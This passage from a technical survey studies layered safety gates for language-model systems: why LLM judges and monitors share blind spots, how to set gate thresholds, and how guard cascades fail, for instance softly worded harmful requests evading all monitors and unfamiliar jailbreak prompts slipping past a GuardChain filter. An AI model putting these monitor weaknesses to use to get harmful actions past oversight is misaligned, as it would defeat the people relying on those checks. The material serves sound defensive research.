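The experiment covered one small application, and it didn't show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular system will benefit.

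A theory from the previous year explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assign each input a difficulty θ, the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. For any one input, two programs picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

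share of inputs on which both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the joint failure rate is higher than the product.

The same argument applies to gates. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 faulty items are obvious and every gate catches them. The other 100 are subtle, and each gate misses a random half of them, so its miss rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Two gates in a row will both miss about 25 items, a quarter of the subtle ones, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives only 2.5. In a worked example from Littlewood and colleagues, all the difficulty lies in 1% of the inputs, and the joint failure rate is 110 times the product of the separate failure rates.

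The dependence a team measures therefore depends partly on the mix of faults in its test set. If the team tested only the 900 obvious faults, it would find no joint misses, and if it tested only the 100 subtle ones, it would find a joint miss rate of 25%, the product of the two 50% miss rates. In neither case would it see the dependence that appears when the two kinds are mixed, as they are in real traffic.

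Gates that work in different ways may fail on different items. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative. If a second gate catches all 100 subtle faults and its 50 misses are all among the obvious ones, the two gates together miss no faults, whereas gates that failed independently would be expected to miss some.

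Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn against pairing two programs only because they fail on different inputs. If one of them fails much more often, the pair can be worse than a pair of similar, reliable programs. They conclude that builders have to measure the dependence between the programs' failures.

### How much language models' errors overlap

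*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether gates fail on the same cases. The gates check actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. All five classified the same 560 actions that a gate should block.

Two of the judges, both Anthropic models, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. The pattern rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with the other judges as the Anthropic models shared with each other.

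This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for using different methods, with some reservations. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and other infrastructure, which they weren't written for, and a gate that misses half the faults is a poor second layer even if it fails independently of the first. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, where every gate missed most cases, the failures of the pairs of rules and judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in these tests was trying to defeat the gates, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can look for actions that neither gate catches.

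Improving a gate's own score may not improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals to a human counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

A fair comparison must also count the false alarms that an extra layer adds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than independence predicts. The best single monitor let 153 requests through at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best pair let 108 through, but at a false-positive rate of 1.8%, and the best single monitor let 116 through at that same rate.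 Karne also held the pairs to a combined rate of 1%, with a request flagged if either monitor flagged it, and no pair beat the best single monitor. All seven monitors together let 184 through.

Karne found that the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Softly worded harmful requests are therefore difficult for all of them, which is the kind of shared difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described.

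Studies outside safety suggest that shared errors are common among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two gates with more accurate ones might therefore increase the overlap in their errors. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate.

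Shared errors also limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Knight and Leveson's, using programs written by twelve language models. They found that a vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

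Several studies express the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ̄)

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. This ρ̄ has nothing to do with the corrector's break rate ρ.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
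| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.39, the effective number can't exceed 2.6, however many judges a team adds. In the nine-judge study, all nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The effective number describes how much evidence a set of votes contains, but it doesn't give the miss rate of redundant layers, partly because it pools different kinds of error.

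A gate can also share errors with the model it checks. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that checkers built on language models often fail for the same reasons as the systems they check. If so, a gate may do well on faults people wrote for a test but worse on those its own pipeline's model produces.

### Guarantees that don't carry over

A mathematical guarantee for each stage doesn't necessarily give a guarantee for the whole pipeline. Some classifiers come with a certificate that no change to an input below a given size will alter the classifier's answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that such a change can still alter the answer of a cascade of these classifiers, even if every certificate is correct.

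The cascade described by Mangal and colleagues tries its classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose the first classifier labels an image "cat" without a certificate and the second labels it "dog" with one, so the cascade returns "dog". After a tiny change to the image, the first classifier can certify its "cat" label, so the cascade returns "cat" even though neither classifier's label has changed. Mangal and colleagues also describe a form of weighted voting that does preserve the guarantee that such small changes won't alter a certified answer.

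A gated safety pipeline can fail in the same way, because a small change in wording may change the gate's decision and route the item differently. A proof about the corrector applies only to the items that reach it.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* notes that guarantees for some cascades of language models limit how far the results may differ from those of a reference model, not from the truth. If the cheaper model and the reference model make the same mistake, the answer is wrong even though the guarantee holds.

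### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, a team runs every gate on the same labelled items with the gating switched off, so that each gate classifies every item whatever the others decided. A chain that is already running can't supply this data, because its second gate never receives the items that the first one passed. The team then makes one table for faulty items and another for sound ones. For the two Anthropic judges in Yang's study, the table for the 560 faulty items looks like this:

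| | Second judge catches | Second judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| First judge catches | 471 | 30 |
| First judge misses | 30 | 29 |

Both judges missed 29 of the 560 faulty items, a joint miss rate of 5.2%. Subtracting the product of their individual miss rates gives a covariance of about 0.041. The overlap is clearer in the bottom row, where the second judge missed 49% of the items the first one missed, compared with 10.5% of all faulty items.

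With more than two gates, the team should count directly how often all of them fail, because correlations between pairs don't determine that number. In Yang's study, all four judges missed the same 19 of the 560 actions when referrals to a human counted as misses. Adding the rules reduced the number to two.

A joint miss rate based on few events needs a confidence interval. For the two judges, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 7.4%, far above the 1.1% that independence predicts. The rules and the judge they were paired with both missed only seven actions, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be about a third of the predicted 1.4% or nearly double it. Yang therefore reports that, for the pairs of rules and judge, the study neither detected dependence nor established independence.

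Finding no joint misses can also be weak evidence. On one of Yang's three sets, with 129 faulty actions, no faulty action got past both the rules and any one judge, but the confidence interval for the joint miss rate still reaches 2.8%. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. For redundant gates, that means about 4,600 faulty items, none of which gets past both gates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

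Sound items are usually easier to collect. For the chain with false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, a test on 10,000 sound items should produce about two joint false alarms if the errors are independent and 100 if they overlap completely. A test of this size can therefore rule out complete overlap, but it can't confirm independence.

The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as a catch only if somebody is there to review it. The team should record which model version produced each verdict. For one judge, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a version Yang hadn't requested, usually with no other sign of the change.

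The combined recall and false-positive rate from these tables are r_d and φ in the error equation. A cautious builder uses the low end of the interval for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate. For the two judges as redundant layers, this gives a recall of 92.6%, whereas multiplying their miss rates would imply 98.9%.

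## Setting the gate's threshold when the corrector is imperfect

A team has to choose the gate's threshold before it can put a recall and a false-positive rate into the error equation. The right choice depends on the corrector as well as the gate. The gate can flag items that are probably fine if the corrector repairs most faults and rarely damages a sound answer, but it should require much stronger evidence if the corrector replaces each flagged answer with a refusal.

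### From Chow's rule to a corrector that can fail

If a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and withholding a verdict has a smaller loss, Chow's rule is to withhold whenever the probability of being wrong exceeds the loss for withholding. If that loss is 0.1, for example, the classifier answers only when its top answer has a probability of at least 90%. When a fallible corrector handles the withheld cases, the expected loss from its failures has to replace the fixed loss for withholding.

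Let p be the chance that an item is faulty, given its score. As before, C_h is the cost of a faulty item that reaches the user and C_d the cost of a damaged one. Let c be the cost of the correction itself, such as computing time or a reviewer's attention. The two options have these expected costs:

passing the item: p · C_h

correcting it: p · (1 − r_p) · C_h + (1 − p) · ρ · C_d + c

Correcting is cheaper if the harm it prevents, p · r_p · C_h, is greater than the expected damage plus c. Solving for p gives the threshold:

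p > (ρ · C_d + c) / (r_p · C_h + ρ · C_d)

A perfect corrector has r_p = 1 and ρ = 0, so correction is worthwhile when p > c / C_h. With C_h set to 1, this is Chow's rule, which is to withhold the verdict "sound" when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of rejecting. If c is greater than r_p · C_h, the threshold is above 100% and correction is never worthwhile.

With the running example's repair rate of 90% and break rate of 5%, equal costs and c = 0, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. If harm is 100 times as costly as damage, it falls to about 0.0006. The next table compares this rewriter with a corrector that refuses, which stops every fault but withholds every sound answer it receives:

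| Corrector | Harm and damage equally bad | Harm 20 times as bad | Harm 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 5.3% | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| Refusal | 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The same gate needs very different thresholds for the two correctors. At the highest cost ratio, the rewriter's threshold is below the base rate of 0.1%, so rewriting an item would be worthwhile even with no information from the gate. This is true only if the rewrite itself has almost no cost. If its cost is a twentieth of that of a damaged answer, the threshold rises to 0.11%, just above the base rate.

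A team with both correctors can use two thresholds. If harm is 20 times as bad as damage, and a damaged answer is no worse than a refusal, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass items whose probability of being harmful is below 0.28%, rewrite those between 0.28% and 32%, and refuse those above 32%. Above 32%, the rewriter's expected failures outweigh the good answers that refusing would withhold.

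The threshold can be lower still when a flag only triggers another check. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes for detecting conversations that might lead to significant harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. But they consider higher false-positive rates acceptable if a flag only triggers further analysis, and at rates of 20% to 40% their probes catch far more.

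### Why the best F1 score gives the wrong threshold

Many teams choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the gate in the running example has four settings, and the example has used the last one so far. The repair and break rates are the same at every setting, and the last column counts each missed harm as 100 damaged answers.

| Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Bad outputs per million | Cost if harm is 100 times as bad |
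|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02% | 0.67 | 470 | 46,010 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.57 | 330 | 28,050 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.26 | 440 | 19,250 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.16 | 645 | 15,000 |

F1 is highest at the strictest setting, but other settings can be better. If harm and damage are equally bad, the next setting is better because it leaves 140 fewer bad outputs. If harm is 100 times as bad as damage, the loosest setting is better than the strictest because its weighted total of harm and damage is a third as large.

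The table also shows that a pipeline can help overall and still have a poor threshold. At the loosest setting, the gate's precision is 8.7%, above the 5.3% needed to break even, but this is an average over all flagged items. Moving from 80% to 90% recall adds 4,096 flagged items, of which only 100 (2.4%) are faulty. That is below the break-even precision, so correcting these items does more harm than good. The threshold should therefore be checked against the precision among the last items flagged, as well as the average precision.

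We can work out which threshold F1 favours. The score equals

F1 = 2 · flagged faulty items / (all faulty items + all flagged items)

Flagging one more item that has probability p of being unsafe adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current score. If a gate is tuned to maximize F1 and its best F1 is 0.9, its threshold is therefore 45%, regardless of what the corrector does or how harmful a miss would be.

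F1 also depends on the proportion of faults in the test set. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They point out that a gate that flagged every prompt in one of their test sets would score an F1 of 0.985, because 97% of the prompts were attacks.

The score is even less informative when a guard can decline to decide. The guard in *UniGuard* (2026) decides cases when it is confident and defers the rest to a person or a stronger model. *UniGuard* tuned the confidence threshold for the highest F1 on the cases the guard decided, provided that it decided at least 80% of all cases. On new test sets, a version trained to have better calibrated confidence decided about three-quarters of cases, but one without that training decided only about two-fifths.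 A guard that decides so few can score well by deciding only easy cases and deferring most cases to reviewers.

### When the first stage's confidence is enough

The threshold formula uses one repair rate and one break rate for every item. If these rates vary, two items with the same p may need different treatment. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyse this problem for a cascade in which a second classifier's answer replaces the first one's. They prove that the best rule is to send an item on if

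chance that the second is right − chance that the first is right > cost of using the second

Suppose the first classifier has a 60% chance of being right about each of two pictures, A and B. The second classifier has a 95% chance of being right about A and a 30% chance of being right about B. If using the second classifier is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points, only picture A should be passed to it. The first classifier's confidence is the same for both pictures, so no threshold on that confidence can separate them.

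The gate can rely on the first classifier's confidence alone when that confidence ranks items in the same order as the difference between the two classifiers' chances of being correct. This holds, for example, when the second classifier is equally likely to err on every item. If the second classifier never errs, the rule reduces to Chow's.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the rule of deferring on low confidence with pairs of image classifiers. It worked about as well as more elaborate rules when both classifiers had been trained on all kinds of images. It did worse when the second classifier was a specialist, trained on pictures of dogs and only 2% or 4% of the other training images, because the rule sent it many pictures it couldn't classify. A corrector that looks up chemical formulas is a similar specialist, so calling it won't help when the uncertainty is about a historical date.

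Confidence also performed poorly when some of the training labels were random. Both classifiers were close to guessing on the affected images, so sending those images to the larger one used up the budget without improving the answers. A safety gate may have the same problem with requests that human labellers can't agree on. The third problem was a change in the mix of classes between training and testing, which the larger classifier handled better.

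In all three cases, Jitkrittum and colleagues got better results by training a small network to predict, from the first classifier's output, how much the second would help. But if the second classifier's errors are unpredictable, the network can do no better than the first classifier's confidence. In one experiment, the network fitted the training data closely but failed on new images, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

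A corrector has the equivalent problem when it repairs easy faults much more often than hard ones. Suppose it repairs 98% of 900 obvious faults but only 18% of 100 subtle ones. Its average repair rate is 90%, which gives a threshold of 5.3% if damaging a sound item is as bad as leaving a fault unrepaired. For subtle faults alone, the threshold should be about 22%. A gate set at 5.3% would therefore send the corrector items with a 10% chance of having a subtle fault, and correcting 1,000 of them would repair 18 and damage 45.

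Subtle faults tend to score lower than obvious ones, so many of them lie close to the threshold, where the average repair rate is most misleading. Lowering the threshold sends more of them to the corrector, which reduces the average repair rate. A team that uses its old repair rate to predict the effect of a lower threshold will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit.

### Tuning the stages together

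In the systems that Trapeznikov and colleagues study, each stage either classifies an item or orders a further measurement. One of their examples is a search for explosives, with an infrared imager first, then a slower millimetre-wave scanner and finally a human inspection. They replace Chow's fixed cost of rejection with the cost-to-go, which is the price of the next measurement plus the expected losses at all later stages. A stage gives a verdict if

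probability of its best answer > 1 − cost-to-go

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and running the next scan adds a loss of 0.05. If the later stages never err, the current stage should decide only when it is more than 95% confident. If they would still get this item wrong 15% of the time, the expected loss from passing it on is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so the current stage should decide whenever it is more than 80% confident. The current stage should therefore pass on fewer items of the kinds that later stages often get wrong.

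Trapeznikov and colleagues learn such a system from examples by giving each stage two classifiers, one biased towards each verdict. An item moves on when the two disagree. Training begins with every item going to the last stage. The algorithm trains the stages from last to first, then forward again, and repeats. After each step it updates which items reach the later stages and the penalty they would incur there. It settles on a solution that small changes can't improve, though a better one may exist. In a simulation where the two stages measured different properties, setting the first threshold by that stage's confidence alone gave significantly worse results.

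This training requires measurements from every stage for every example, so in a safety pipeline the team would have to run the corrector on a labelled sample that includes items the gate normally passes. The sample would also need enough items that reach the later stage, because Trapeznikov and colleagues' guarantee for that stage is weak when few items reach it.

Learning to defer applies a similar idea to a classifier that can hand cases to experts. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats withholding a verdict as the special case of one expert with a constant cost. In the single-stage version of learning to defer, the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together. In the two-stage version, the classifiers already exist and only the deferral rule is trained. Most teams that build pipelines from existing models can use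 only the two-stage version. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) warns that two-stage methods can favour the majority expert when the experts are unevenly represented, and proposes a training loss that corrects for this.

If the expert is a person, the repair rate may depend on the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that most research on deferral assumes an expert with constant accuracy, whereas human reviewers tire. Lowering the threshold sends reviewers more cases, which may make them less accurate on every case. The team then has to choose the threshold and the workload together.

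Majhi and colleagues' pipeline, GuardChain, shows how much accuracy a pipeline can lose even when each stage is good enough alone. Its first stage is a filter that matches text patterns. The second is LightGBM, a classifier that needs little compute, and the third is a small neural network that needs more and handles the cases on which LightGBM is uncertain. On familiar kinds of attacks, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the filter in front lowered F1 to 0.909, roughly tripling the number of errors per attack caught. Adding the neural network raised F1 only to 0.911, because just 1.9% of prompts reached it. The filter had already decided about 18% of the prompts, and no later stage could reverse those decisions.

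### The Gemini probe cascade

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives". Hard negatives are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past data breach.

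The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks apply to rates. Because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single missed attack counts as much worse than a single false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, the factor is about 10,000.

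Kramár and colleagues had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1, and raised it because the miss rates were extremely high. The probe they selected for further experiments had missed 16.7% of short attacks under the old weights and missed 8.6% under the new ones. Its false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%. The change also reversed a ranking. Under the old weights, this probe had a lower weighted error than either Gemini 2.5 Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as classifiers (0.88%, against 1.32% and 0.94%). Under the new weights, both language models did better than the probe:

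| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 10.6% |

The probe is better at known jailbreaks, and Flash is better at attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. The two-threshold cascade can therefore benefit from sending the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Researchers at Anthropic had tested a similar arrangement earlier.

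To find the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model classifying every prompt. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as attacks. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call saved. The two ends don't affect each other, so this method quickly finds the whole curve of error against number of calls.

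Kramár and colleagues' cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, and they put its cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts it sends to Flash. In their main comparison, they say the setting with the lowest error sends 8% of prompts to Flash, but in an appendix they say about 3%. A fiftieth of the cost fits 3% better than 8%, unless the prompts sent to Flash are much shorter than average or the cost refers to a different setting.

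Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. We would expect this from Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule when the probe is right about some prompts that the larger model gets wrong. The size of the cascade's advantage is uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap, and because Kramár and colleagues drew the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which can make the best point look better than it would on new prompts. They considered this acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

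The weights also don't account for what happens after a flag. If they are right for a system that refuses flagged requests, a team that switches to a rewriter should multiply the weight on misses by the repair rate and the weight on false alarms by the break rate. With the running example's rates, and assuming that a damaged answer is as bad as a refusal, the weight on misses falls from 5 to 4.5 and the weight on false alarms falls from 50 to 2.5. The miss rate then has more weight than the false-alarm rate, so the threshold should be much lower.

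### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold formula requires a probability, but a gate's raw score may not be one. A gate is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies of faults, so that, for example, 20% of the items it scores at 0.2 are faulty. The usual measure of miscalibration groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

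*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) measured this gap for 18 guard models on ten benchmarks and found that it ranged from 6% to 28%. Fitting a correction curve to the scores reduced the gap to less than 2.5% in most cases. The researchers then built a cascade in which a guard with 2 billion parameters deferred uncertain inputs to one with 8 billion. The cascade's accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger guard's, at 55% lower cost. The Gemini cascade saved far more because a probe costs almost nothing to run, and the cascade also had a lower error than its larger model. But the two studies used different data and different measures of error, so the comparison doesn't show that probes make better first stages.

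*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) converts a small model's uncertainty into a calibrated probability of error, then finds the cheapest threshold that meets a quality target. On 75,000 requests to find names and similar terms in text, this reduced computing costs by 31%.

A correction curve can't fix a gate's poor ranking, because faulty and sound items that have the same score before correction still have the same score afterwards. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) finds that ranking quality limits routing more than miscalibration does. A team with enough labelled traffic can skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest measured total loss.

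Some gates offer almost no choice of threshold because nearly all their scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were practically zero or one, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard trained to give only the label had scores spread across the range, and a simple adjustment reduced its calibration gap from 4.3% to 1.5%.

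A gate's calibration also applies only to a particular mix of faulty and sound items. Safety test sets are often about half faulty, while real traffic may contain one fault in 1,000. The odds of a fault then differ by a factor of 999, so an item with a 5.3% chance of being faulty in real traffic would score about 98% on a gate calibrated on a balanced set. If a team set that gate's threshold at 5.3%, the gate would flag items whose true chance of being faulty was only about one in 18,000.

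A gate's calibration can fail on new kinds of attack. GuardChain sends a prompt to its neural network if LightGBM's score is within 0.15 of 0.5. When Majhi and colleagues tested it on attacks from sources absent from the training data, LightGBM passed 2,307 of 3,196 (72%) with scores outside this band, so the network never received them. LightGBM relies on word frequencies and gives almost no weight to unfamiliar vocabulary. On this set, the network alone had an F1 of 0.981, while the pipeline had 0.573, or 0.478 when the band was narrowed to within 0.05 of 0.5. Widening the band helps with prompts that score just outside it, but not with attacks that score close to zero.

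### Routing by expected benefit

Other guard cascades are designed to identify which items the larger model would help with. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues observe that a small guard handles many prompts reliably and only a small fraction need a larger one, so they train a router to pick out the hard ones. McKenzie and colleagues use a simpler method. Because their probe's scores are poorly calibrated, they send a language model the prompts whose scores are closest to the median, then average the two models' scores.

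*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that occur when only inputs with probe scores near the median are sent to the language model. In one example, the probe correctly classified a wrist scan report as low-stakes, but its score was close enough to the median that the report was sent to the language model, which misclassified it. In another, the probe confidently misclassified a conversation about damaging someone's car, so the conversation was never sent to the language model, which would have classified it correctly.

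Their alternative trains a second probe to predict how much the language model would improve the verdict, which is close to Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule. When the cascade could send up to 35% of prompts to a strong language model, this method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over McKenzie and colleagues' method. The gain was 6.6 points with a weak model that was worse on average than the first probe in all four datasets, because the second probe identified the few prompts on which the weak model was better. The system sent only about 35% of prompts even when it was allowed to send 80%.

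Pona and colleagues also tested how reliably a threshold chosen on one sample works on another. They set a target of at least 80% accuracy and randomly split their data in two 500 times. When they chose a threshold simply because it met the target on the first part, it missed the target on the second part in 43.6% of trials. Their own method, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it, failed in 5.6%. However, it found no acceptable threshold in about a third of the trials, and when it did find one, it sent an average of 45% of prompts to the language model, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

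## Testing the corrector on the cases the gate sends it

A corrector receives only the items the gate flags. In the running example, the gate flags 950 faulty items and 9,990 sound ones, so 91% of the corrector's inputs need no correction. A team that develops its corrector on known faults learns only how the corrector handles the faulty 9%.

Suppose the team has to choose between two correctors. The first repairs 95% of faulty items and damages 10% of sound ones, while the second repairs 85% and damages 2%. A test on known faults would favor the first, but in the running pipeline it would leave about 1,100 bad outputs in a million, more than the 1,000 there would be with no pipeline. The second would leave about 390.

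The team has to measure both the repair rate and the break rate on items that the real gate flagged. Sound answers that set off a false alarm often resemble faults, and the same resemblance may mislead the corrector. A rewrite is more likely to strip useful content from an answer to a nurse's question about sedative overdoses than from one about train times. The flagged faults also differ from faults in general, because the ones the gate can't recognise never reach the corrector. If the team replaces the gate or moves its threshold, it has to measure both rates again.

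A random sample of 1,000 flagged items from the running example would contain about 87 faulty items and 913 sound ones. The 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the repair rate and 1.4 for the break rate. But the break rate applies to ten times as many items, so its smaller margin amounts to about 140 bad outputs in a million, compared with 60 for the repair rate.

### A database as gate and corrector

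Polat and colleagues measured both stages of their chemistry pipeline. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B 528 prompts about molecules and crystals, ranging from well-known to recently reported. A program extracted the claims it could check and settled each with the least demanding check that would work. About 41% of the claims needed only a syntax check, 49% required looking up the substance's identity in a database, and 10% required looking up a tabulated property.

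Among answers that contained a readable molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. If answers without a readable formula count as failures, the error rate after correction is 25%. Most of the gain came from Qwen, whose error rate fell from 46% to 1%, and DeepSeek, whose rate fell from 20% to 2%. Claude's fell only from 10% to 8%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 1% to zero.

The pipeline did less for the other two main kinds of claim, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (the symmetry classes of crystals):

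| Claim | Answers compared | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 444 | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 369 | 45 | 18 |
| Space group | 258 | 5 | 7 |

These counts compare one run without correction to the majority result of three runs with correction, so some of the changes may be variation between runs.

The repair rate ranged from 80% to 97%, depending on the kind of claim. Recall varied far more, from 19% for formation energies to 82% for formulas and a high of 94%. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection, rather than repair, limits their pipeline.

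That conclusion may not apply to other correctors. The model only had to adopt a value that the pipeline gave it, while a corrector that must remove dangerous advice from an answer and keep the rest has no such value to copy. The values used for grading also came from the same databases as the values given to the model, so adopting a wrong entry could have counted as a successful repair.

A corrector of this kind can spoil correct answers when its reference is wrong. On physical constants, every correct answer from Claude and GPT-5.5 that the pipeline spoiled had first been falsely flagged. The main cause was a constant with two accepted values, one for each of two standard pressures. The models gave the modern value, but the reference table held the older one. After the researchers updated the table and reran the test, the number of spoiled answers from these two models fell from five to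 zero. They had also added a filter to suppress doubtful flags, but it suppressed none.

The gate may also send the corrector claims that are irrelevant to the user's question. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks whose final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. The gate flagged something in 58% of cases, but 203 of the 205 audited flags concerned claims that played no part in the answer. The share of correct final answers fell from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be chance, and rewriting made 8% of the originally correct answers wrong. When the researchers added a check on the final quantity itself, accuracy rose to 90%.

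### Recall on stored text and in the running pipeline

There are two ways to measure the gate's recall. The easier one is to run the gate on a stored set of answers whose faults are known. The other gives in-loop recall, which is recall measured while the full pipeline runs. Polat and colleagues did both, and the in-loop figures were lower:

| Claim | Recall on stored text | In-loop recall |
|---|---|---|
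| Molecular formula | 92% | 82% |
| Formation energy | 31% | 19% |

The stored answers stay the same, but in the running pipeline the model writes a new answer each time. The gate can flag a claim only if the model states it again in a form the program can read. The model may leave out the number or put it next to the name of a different compound. Polat and colleagues also mention when the check runs.

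Part of the gap may come from how they counted misses. They took the answers that were wrong in a run without correction and counted how many the gate flagged in a new run. If the model got one of them right the second time, the gate had nothing to flag, but the answer still counted as a miss.

The error equation came close to the observed error rate for formulas because Polat and colleagues used the in-loop recall. Using the stored-text recall of 92% would have lowered the prediction from 4.5% to 2.4%, little more than half the observed rate.

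An average over several models can also hide a gate that doesn't work for one of them. Qwen got 59% of its formation energies wrong, more than any other model, and the gate caught none of the 57 errors that counted towards its in-loop recall. So the corrector received none of them, and Qwen's results hardly changed.

### More flags without more repairs

Polat and colleagues tried to raise the low recall on formation energies with a second detector, which compared several of the model's answers to the same question and flagged the claim if they disagreed. It ran only when the database check had flagged nothing. In-loop recall rose from 19% to 94–95% where the program could read the values, but the error rate stayed the same or rose slightly.

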